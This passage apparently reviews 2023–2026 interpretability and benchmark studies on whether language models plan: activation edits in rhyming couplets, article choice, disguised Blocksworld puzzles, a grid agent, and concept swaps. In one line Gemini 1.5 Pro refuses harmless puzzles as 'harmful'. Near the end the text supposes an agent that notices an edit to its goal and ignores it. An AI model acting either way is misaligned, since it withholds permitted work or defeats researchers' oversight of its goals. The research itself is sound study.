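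In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave a model a first line that ended with "dark". They also ran the model on the same line with "night" in its place, and copied the first-layer activations for "night" into the run with "dark". The model finished the couplet with "a strange and eerie light". When they copied "joy" into a line that ended with "bliss", the children in the poem "became a toy". Activations in such an early layer mostly record which word is there, so the model responded as if the researchers had retyped the word.

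A model that ignored the rhyme until the last word would also have ended with "light". The edit is like moving the cheese in the picture of the maze, because it changes the problem and the model then solves it in its usual way. It can still reveal backward planning if the words in between lead to the new rhyme, wherever the model got that rhyme from. But it doesn't show that the researcher replaced a target the model had already chosen.

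In most of Ma and Rui's models, copying the rhyme word's activations worked at later layers too. By then, the activations may record both the word and the sound needed for the next line. The sound is closer to a goal than the word is, but it is still information about the first line.

The line break is a better place for an edit because it has no sound of its own. Ma and Rui tested whether 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion weights, use what they represent there. Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in many of these models, and generally did so better in the larger ones. The team then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma 3 27B regularly switched to that rhyme, in 63% of attempts at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In the other models, the information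 that the probes detected had almost no effect on the ending. Huang and Chang found the same gap between what probes could detect and what affected the output in their counting network.

In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the rhyme word to the line break. Editing the rhyme word works well in the early layers but largely stops working around layer 30 of 62, where editing the line break begins to work. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads. Passing the new rhyme through only those heads produced it 57% of the time, about nine-tenths as often as replacing everything at the line break. They tested only five pairs of first lines, and they checked the final rhyme but not the words leading up to it.

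Maar and colleagues' results agree with this. Adding their vector at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Maar and colleagues also blocked later tokens in Gemma 3 27B from reading the rhyme word, the line break or both. The model still planned well when either was available but rhymed poorly when both were blocked. It seems to keep the rhyme in both places, so editing one may leave the old target active in the other.

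A model might represent the rhyme sound "-ight" at the line break without representing a particular word. To see whether they could insert one word, Maar and colleagues tried to steer the two Gemma models towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme with each other. In the one couplet they report in detail, steering at the line break changed the probability of the target word by at most 20 percentage points in the smaller model and 50 in the larger.

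The "green" edit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a better example of a goal edit than any of the rhyme edits in open models, because it was more specific. The word "green" itself usually appeared, even though the first line of the poem gave no reason for it. If the edit had only changed the required sound, lines ending in "seen" or "queen" would have worked equally well.

### Edits just before the rhyme

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026), Jacopin set out to replicate the Haiku result on two small open models and seemed to confirm it. Jacopin uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a model commits to an answer early and none of its later layers correct it.

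Jacopin gave Gemma 2 2B a four-line poem whose third line ended with "about" and whose fourth stopped one word short, at "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin then suppressed the model's features for words that rhyme with "about" and inserted a feature for "around", making this edit at one token at a time. The probability of "around" rose to 0.46 when the edit was made at the last token, but stayed near 0.00000005 when it was made at any other.

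Jacopin tried 136 combinations of poem and inserted word, and the effect was largest at the last token in 95 of them (70%). The 70% for Haiku is a different measure, which is how often the inserted word appeared. In Jacopin's experiment, the word's probability reached 10% in only nine of the 136 cases.

The edit also came too late to test for a route, since the inserted word was the next word. Raising a feature for "around" just before the model chooses may simply make "around" more likely, as an edit in the last layer of a maze network might make "left" more likely. In July 2026, Jacopin revised the paper to add that edits at the line break have no effect in these models, and now claims only that the effect is concentrated at one token.

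*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) casts doubt on how much even this concentration means. In all seven combinations of model and transcoder it tested, inserted features had their greatest effect at a single token, but anything the researchers inserted had the most influence at that token, whatever it stood for. Edits at the line break never changed the rhyme in 444 test pairs and 8,640 complete lines, although the same edits did change it when made just before the rhyming word. The study concludes that these models choose the rhyme as they write it.

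The study leaves open two ways a plan could exist. Planning may appear only in larger models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is, by the study's estimate, 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models it tested. The small models might also store a plan in a form that the transcoders can't detect. Ma and Rui's experiments make the second explanation less likely. Copying all of a layer's activations at the line break should transfer a plan whatever its form, but this almost never changed the rhyme in small models from three families.

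The studies disagree much less once we compare what each one edited and measured:

| Study | Where the edit went | Effect on the ending | Did the words in between lead there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Line break | A particular word, in 70% of cases | In some examples, but the team didn't score this |
| Maar and colleagues | Last word of the first line, or line break | New rhyme in all models, but from the line break mainly in two Gemma models | Yes, in the regeneration test |
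| Hanna and Ameisen | End of the first line | New rhyme about 40% of the time in larger models | No clear sign |
| Ma and Rui | Last word of the first line, or line break | New rhyme, but from the line break only in Gemma 3 27B | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Every token in turn | Higher probability for the next word, mostly from the last token | No words in between |
| *Planning or Improvisation?* | Line break, or just before the rhyme | New rhyme only from just before it | No new rhyme to lead to from the line break |

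Size doesn't fully explain which models use the line break. Gemma 2 9B does, while Llama 3.1 70B does not. Nobody has yet explained why they differ.

### A route one word long

Evidence that a later word influences an earlier one is stronger when the two are next to each other. English speakers have to know whether the next word is "accountant" or "doctor" before they choose between "an" and "a". Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The two smallest models always continued with "a". The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

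Features related to accounting were active before the model chose the article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched such features off, the correct "an" became less likely. When they multiplied them by five in cases that a model had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. None of these changes had much effect on how likely "a" was, perhaps because the models use it by default.

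A less interesting explanation for this result is that the feature for "accountant" might happen to raise the score for "an" directly, as a side effect of the numbers it adds. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features so that only direct effects remained. The effects became much weaker, so part of the influence passes through other features, including ones that stand for saying "a" or "an".

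Maar and colleagues found the same connection by steering answers to questions. They used pairs of answers such as "elephant" and "whale" and added a vector near the end of the question. In all 23 models, this made the new answer more common and shifted the article ("a" or "an") to match. But when the question strongly suggested the original answer, the new one appeared much less often than it did when a question called for it.

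They also tried a harder case in Gemma 3 27B. The question was how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and the answer began "Now there". The unedited model continued with "are 3". When they added a vector for the answer "1" at the question mark, the model wrote the singular "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time.

To check whether "is" by itself had led the model to write "1", the team typed "is" into the answer themselves and did not edit the activations. The model never wrote "1", so the edit had changed more than the verb. But this question was unusually easy to steer. Over the whole test set, the edit turned "3" into "1" only 9% of the time and never turned "1" into "3". The control also needs repeating for each model, because Hanna and Ameisen found that the largest Qwen-3 models tend to write "1" after someone else types the wrong "is".

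An edit towards "1" may also give the model a false belief about the number of keys without changing its goal. In either case, the model has picked a verb to suit a number it hasn't written yet. But it only had to choose one word from two options, so a stored link from "accountant" to "an" would work as well as planning.

### Stock phrases

Hanna and Ameisen also experimented with prose, which avoids the problem of the rhyme word because a story doesn't have to rhyme. They found features that stood for a particular word and were active before the model wrote it. They then raised the activation of these features while the model continued the opening of a simple children's story. Without this change, one story had a girl see a cat "and started to follow it". When they raised a feature for "night", she saw a cat "in the night" instead. Raising a feature for "dream" produced phrases such as "recurring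 dream" and "American dream".

An output counted as a full success only if it contained the inserted word, made sense and prepared for the word in a way that the unedited story didn't. Larger models did better, but even the 14-billion-weight model met all three conditions only about 10% of the time. If the researchers raised a feature too far, the model sometimes forced the word in where it didn't fit, or wrote nothing else. Similarly, the features from the "accountant" task often produced the noun in prose, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it.

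Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the models may prepare for a word by favouring familiar phrases that end with it. This would be the language equivalent of a stored goal-action pair. When the target is "night", the model would simply have learned to write "in the" first. "Verdant green" could come about in the same way, and so could "lone white rabbit" in one of the Haiku poems. The regeneration test can't distinguish stock phrases from planning, because a stock phrase makes its last word easy to guess.

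To distinguish planning from reliance on stock phrases, a researcher could block the usual route to the target, as the closed door did in the ring. The researcher would insert "rabbit" at the line break and supply the first few words of the line, chosen so that the usual phrases no longer fit. A model that relied on stock phrases would tend to miss the target or force it in awkwardly, while a model that planned could find another way to lead up to it. The researcher could then use the regeneration test to score the words the model had added. The researcher would need to try many openings, including some for which the model had no obvious phrase.

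Ordinary training may put little pressure on models to learn more than this. During this training, a model always sees the correct previous words, even when its own guess was wrong. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" therefore still sees "an" before it predicts the noun. They expect more pressure to plan when a model trains on text it wrote itself, because it then has to continue from its own mistakes. Maar and colleagues did find stronger signs of planning for rhymes in models with further training to follow instructions. In Hanna and Ameisen's own comparison, such models did slightly worse at choosing between "a" and "an" but much better at choosing between "is" and "are".

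## Is a new goal in the prompt as good a test as an edited one?

Anyone can give a language model a new goal by typing it into the prompt. A researcher can invent a small world, describe its rules, set a goal, and check every step of the model's answer. The goal can be much stranger than reaching a square in a maze and can take many more steps than writing a line of verse.

A typed goal tests whether the whole system can turn a description into a working plan. It doesn't show where the network represents the goal, because a new prompt changes activations everywhere, just as moving the cheese in the picture did for the maze network. Success also doesn't prove that the network plans. The theorem on general agents requires an agent to encode a model of its world, but the agent can do that without using the model to plan.

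When a goal is given in words, the model may also answer by recalling a learned routine instead of planning. For example, it can explain how to change a tyre, with the steps in the right order, because they appeared many times in its training text. Describing a familiar problem in unfamiliar words makes such recall less likely, but the model may then fail because it misinterprets the task, even if it could have planned a solution.

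### Blocksworld in disguise

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle. Blocks stand on a table, alone or in towers, and the goal is to build specified towers by moving one block at a time. Only a block with nothing on top can be moved.

Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave language models 600 of these problems, each with three to five blocks. They then renamed the actions and relations, using unrelated real words in one version (such as "praise" for "stack") and random strings in another. Renaming doesn't change the rules, so it makes no difference to a conventional planning program. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34% of the plain problems, 4% of those with unrelated words and 2% of those with random strings.

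An earlier version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* traces the idea to Drew McDermott's Mystery domain, an older puzzle with disguised names. That version suggests that models whose scores drop may be relying on what the words mean instead of reasoning abstractly.

The results began to change in 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that the best ordinary model solved 63% of the plain problems, but that no ordinary model solved even 5% of the disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that wrote private reasoning before it answered, solved 98% of the plain problems, 53% of those disguised with unrelated words and 37% of those disguised with random strings. It solved only 24% of larger plain problems, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps.

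Later models do far better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks for each of eight puzzles in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and later extended the study to models from 2026. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan and accepted any valid one. In the disguised version, random strings replaced all the names, including those of the objects.

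| Tasks solved | All 360, plain | All 360, disguised | 45 Blocksworld, plain | 45 Blocksworld, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Best planning program | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the plain tasks than the best planning program and almost as many of the disguised ones. The program had 30 minutes for each task. Some of the models' valid plans were more than 200 steps long.

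### Misreading, recognition and routine

A model that does worse with disguised names may be unable to plan without familiar words, or it may plan well but lose track of which string stands for which action. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) renamed more and more of the vocabulary in the same 40 Blocksworld problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, solved 27 of them with the original names, 19 with half the names changed and 16 with all of them changed. In the extra failures, the model wrote actions in the wrong form or gave actions that the rules didn't allow at that point. Writing an action in the wrong form suggests misreading, but a forbidden action could come from misreading or bad planning.

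A researcher can check whether a model is misreading the disguised names by supplying their meanings. When Valmeekam and colleagues did this for GPT-4, it still solved only 10% of the problems, so the unfamiliar names can't have been its only difficulty. However, it had to translate and plan in the same answer, and may have had trouble combining the two. Gemini 1.5 Pro's failure on the disguised prompts isn't evidence about planning, because it refused to answer them on the grounds that answering would be harmful.

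High scores can mislead too, because a model may recognise a disguised puzzle and use methods it learned for the familiar version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight puzzles from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, because the disguise lowered its total by seven tasks in those four puzzles and by seven in the four it never recognised.

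A model can also succeed by following a general routine. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the towers it needed. This works for any arrangement of blocks, so a new goal can't reveal that the model is following a routine. Suppose A, B, C and D form a tower with A at the top, E stands alone, and the goal is to end with A on E and the rest of the tower as it was. A planner can do this in two actions, by lifting A and placing it on E. The routine takes 12 because it dismantles and rebuilds the tower. Corrêa and colleagues' scoring would count both as successes.

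Counting unnecessary actions would help distinguish the routine from a planner. So would changing the rules, which would serve the same purpose as closing a door in the ring. If the table had room for only three towers, the routine would fail, while a planner would look for another way.

### An agent that reads its goal from a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, while it pursues a goal from its prompt. The prompt showed a grid of characters, with A for the agent, G for the goal and # for a wall, and asked for one move at a time along the shortest route. The grids ranged in size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and in layout from open floors to mazes without loops.

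About 87% of the agent's moves were on a shortest route. The figure fell from 100% on open floors to 67% in mazes without loops. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and goal, had no significant effect in 300 pairs of grids. So the agent wasn't just heading for a particular corner, as the maze network tended to. But these changes also wouldn't affect an agent following a simple rule, such as stepping towards G and going round any wall in the way.

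The team then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. When the team removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its moves off the shortest route were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, one of them with a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time.

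The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, a word in the prompt triggered a learned routine that the goal didn't require. The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 3% of moves were off the shortest route, and some of those would have led towards the key by chance. The prompt also explained how keys open doors, which may have encouraged the agent to collect one.

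### The map and the plan inside the agent

To see what the model had encoded about the grid, the team trained probes on its activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to reason. Each probe took a square's coordinates and classified the square as agent, goal, wall or open floor. In 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right for 39% of squares and a small neural network for 76%. The neural-network probe usually found the goal but also marked several neighbouring squares as the goal, and it often missed walls, which matter most for finding a route.

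On average, 58% of the agent's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on its blurred, decoded map. This doesn't show that the agent followed the map, because the real grid predicted its moves better, agreeing with 87% of them compared with 82.5% for the decoded map. The match improved when the team accepted moves that suited any of several likely positions, but a looser standard would tend to improve it anyway.

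Another decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves at once from the activations. Before the model reasoned, the decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time and all of the first five right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. But routes often continue in a straight line, so a decoder can beat random guessing without finding a plan. The decoder might also have computed some of the route itself, although the largest decoder tested wasn't the best.

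After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map decoded from its activations fell from 75% to 60%, while the decoder's accuracy for the next move rose to 66.5%. Sequences of up to four moves became easier to decode, but longer ones became harder. After reasoning, the activations seem to contain less about where the model is going and more about its next step, so a researcher who edits them at that point may change one move without changing the goal.

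### Did the researchers edit the goal?

The team tried something close to a goal edit. They ran the model on pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent, chosen so that no move was right in both, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the agent's next move in 456 runs. Copying all the layers at once changed it, but only when the activations were copied at the grid tokens or at the token just before the move. In all 144 control runs, where the same move was right in both grids, copying left that move unchanged.

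We can learn little about planning from the successful edits. Copying every layer at the grid's tokens is almost the same as retyping the grid, and copying every layer just before the move is close to copying the answer. The team also recorded only the next move, not the route.

The decoded map would allow a more informative edit. As in the Othello-GPT experiments, a researcher could leave the text of the grid unchanged and edit the activations until the probe decoded the goal at an empty square and open floor at G. The researcher would probably have to edit several layers and, as with the maze network, would have to repeat the edit for every move.

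A typed goal would be a useful control for this experiment, like real cheese in the maze. The researcher could run the same model unedited, with G typed on the new square. If the agent reaches that square equally well in both runs, on grids where the shortest route first leads away from it, then the edit supplied the destination and the network found the route.

### Swapping one concept for another

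A method from Anthropic can write a particular concept into a model, and so could be used to write in a goal. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions in the activations of Claude models that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later on. They call their method the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change to the activations *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> at layer ℓ and token *t* affects the final layer's activations at that token and every later token *t*′. Averaging over many positions in 1,000 texts gives a table of numbers:

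*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[ ∂*h*<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, t</sub> ]

The model already has a fixed table *W* that turns its final activations into a score for each token in its vocabulary. Each row of *WJ*<sub>ℓ</sub> is one token's direction at layer ℓ. Averaging over many texts identifies what a direction generally makes the model output, rather than its effect in one text.

To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each direction the activations contain and exchange the two amounts. If there were 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", there would now be 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". If the columns of *V* are the two directions and *c* lists the two amounts, the edit is

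*h*′ = *h* + *V*(*c*<sub>swapped</sub> − *c*)

When the prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. If the researchers replace "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations and leave the rest of the activations unchanged, it answers 6, although neither word appears in the prompt. They tried such swaps on 50 questions with one unstated step. The answer changed to fit the new concept in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

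The direction for "ant" might already contain a little of "6", so the swap would insert the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the unstated concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model still had to compute the answer from the new concept.

### One concept, several uses

An agent uses its goal to choose a route, to recognise that it has arrived and to say what it is doing. An edit that affected only one of these would hardly count as changing the goal.

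Gurnee and colleagues tested whether several computations use the same representation. They replaced Claude's representation of "France" with that of "China", making the same edit in different prompts, and its answers changed from Paris to Beijing, from French to Chinese and from Europe to Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, points out that the edit could have changed at most one answer if the model had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

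The full test covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The right new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction, so the model may sometimes store a concept in a form that the lens does not pick up.

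Some abilities don't depend on these directions. While Claude read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) compare this with their theory of the human brain. They argue that people can use a small amount of information flexibly for almost any task, which they call "global availability", while routine processes run without it. They note that the swaps changed only non-routine behaviour.

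This suggests a way to detect habit in a goal-seeking agent. When its goal is swapped, a model that reasons flexibly from its goal should both name the new goal and head for it. If the model names the new goal but keeps heading for the old one, it may be acting from habit. If it neither names the new goal nor heads for it, the swap probably didn't change the model's representation of its goal.

Dehaene and Naccache also discuss an experiment in which Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name either France or a different country. Removing the direction for "France" from the earlier relevant layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when that was the task, but Claude mistakenly named France about five times as often when it had to name a different country. Claude seems to use this early representation to hold back the obvious answer. An agent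 needs a similar ability when the best route to its target first leads away from it.

### A goal or a step on the way?

Most of these swaps changed a fact rather than a goal. "Spider" is an intermediate step in working out the number of legs, and "Spanish" describes the passage. Two other swaps come closer to changing a goal.

In one experiment, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "night", and it was going to end the second with "the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" produced "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, but this is a single example and "morning light" is a stock phrase.

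In the other, Claude had previously chosen A, and the prompt said whether the result had made it happy or sad. Claude normally chose A again if it had been happy and B if it had been sad. Swapping the directions for repeating and switching reversed both choices. The swap changed Claude's strategy, but the prompt had already named both strategies, and Claude could carry out either by writing a single letter.

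A swap could in principle change a destination. Countries worked best in the swaps, so a researcher might describe a building whose rooms are named after countries, tell the model to go to France, and swap in "China". The swap would have to change the goal but not the map, because exchanging the two countries everywhere would in effect exchange the rooms' names too, and the model should then walk to the same room as before. The basic lens also has directions only for single tokens, so it has none for a goal such as "the square two to the left of the door".

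### When the model writes down its goal

A language model can write pages of reasoning before it acts, and much of its planning may happen there. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more for disguised puzzles than for plain ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

This makes a goal edit harder to interpret. Suppose an edited agent writes that it needs to get to row 3, column 5. The new goal is now in the text, and the agent may follow it even after the researcher removes the edit. From then on, the experiment tests a goal in the prompt. Or the agent may reread the grid, find G somewhere else and correct itself, making an edit that worked at first appear to have failed.

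The model may also notice the edit. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, then added the direction for one word while Claude read the question. Claude named the word in most trials. When the word was "lightning", for example, it first appeared in Claude's answer where Claude reported the thought. Claude was responding to a question, so these reports don't show that an agent would mention an edited goal without being asked. But an agent that noticed the edit might treat the new goal as a mistake and ignore it.

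Writing out its reasoning can also make a model less sensitive to changes in its activations. When the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each token, Claude's scores on maths problems fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. They think the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to keep in its activations. If so, an edit may have less effect once an agent has written down its original goal.

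A researcher could test whether the text or the edit controls the route by moving the reasoning from one run to another. They could first paste the edited agent's written reasoning into a run without the edit. If the agent still goes to the new square, the text alone is enough to send it there. They could then keep the edit but replace the agent's reasoning with what it wrote about its old goal. If the agent still goes to the new square, the edit must be affecting its moves independently of the text.

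The researcher could also make the agent move without writing anything, to see whether the network can find a route in its activations alone. The network may then fail on routes it finds easily when it can write. So the researcher should first type the new goal into the prompt and measure how long a route the agent can find without writing.
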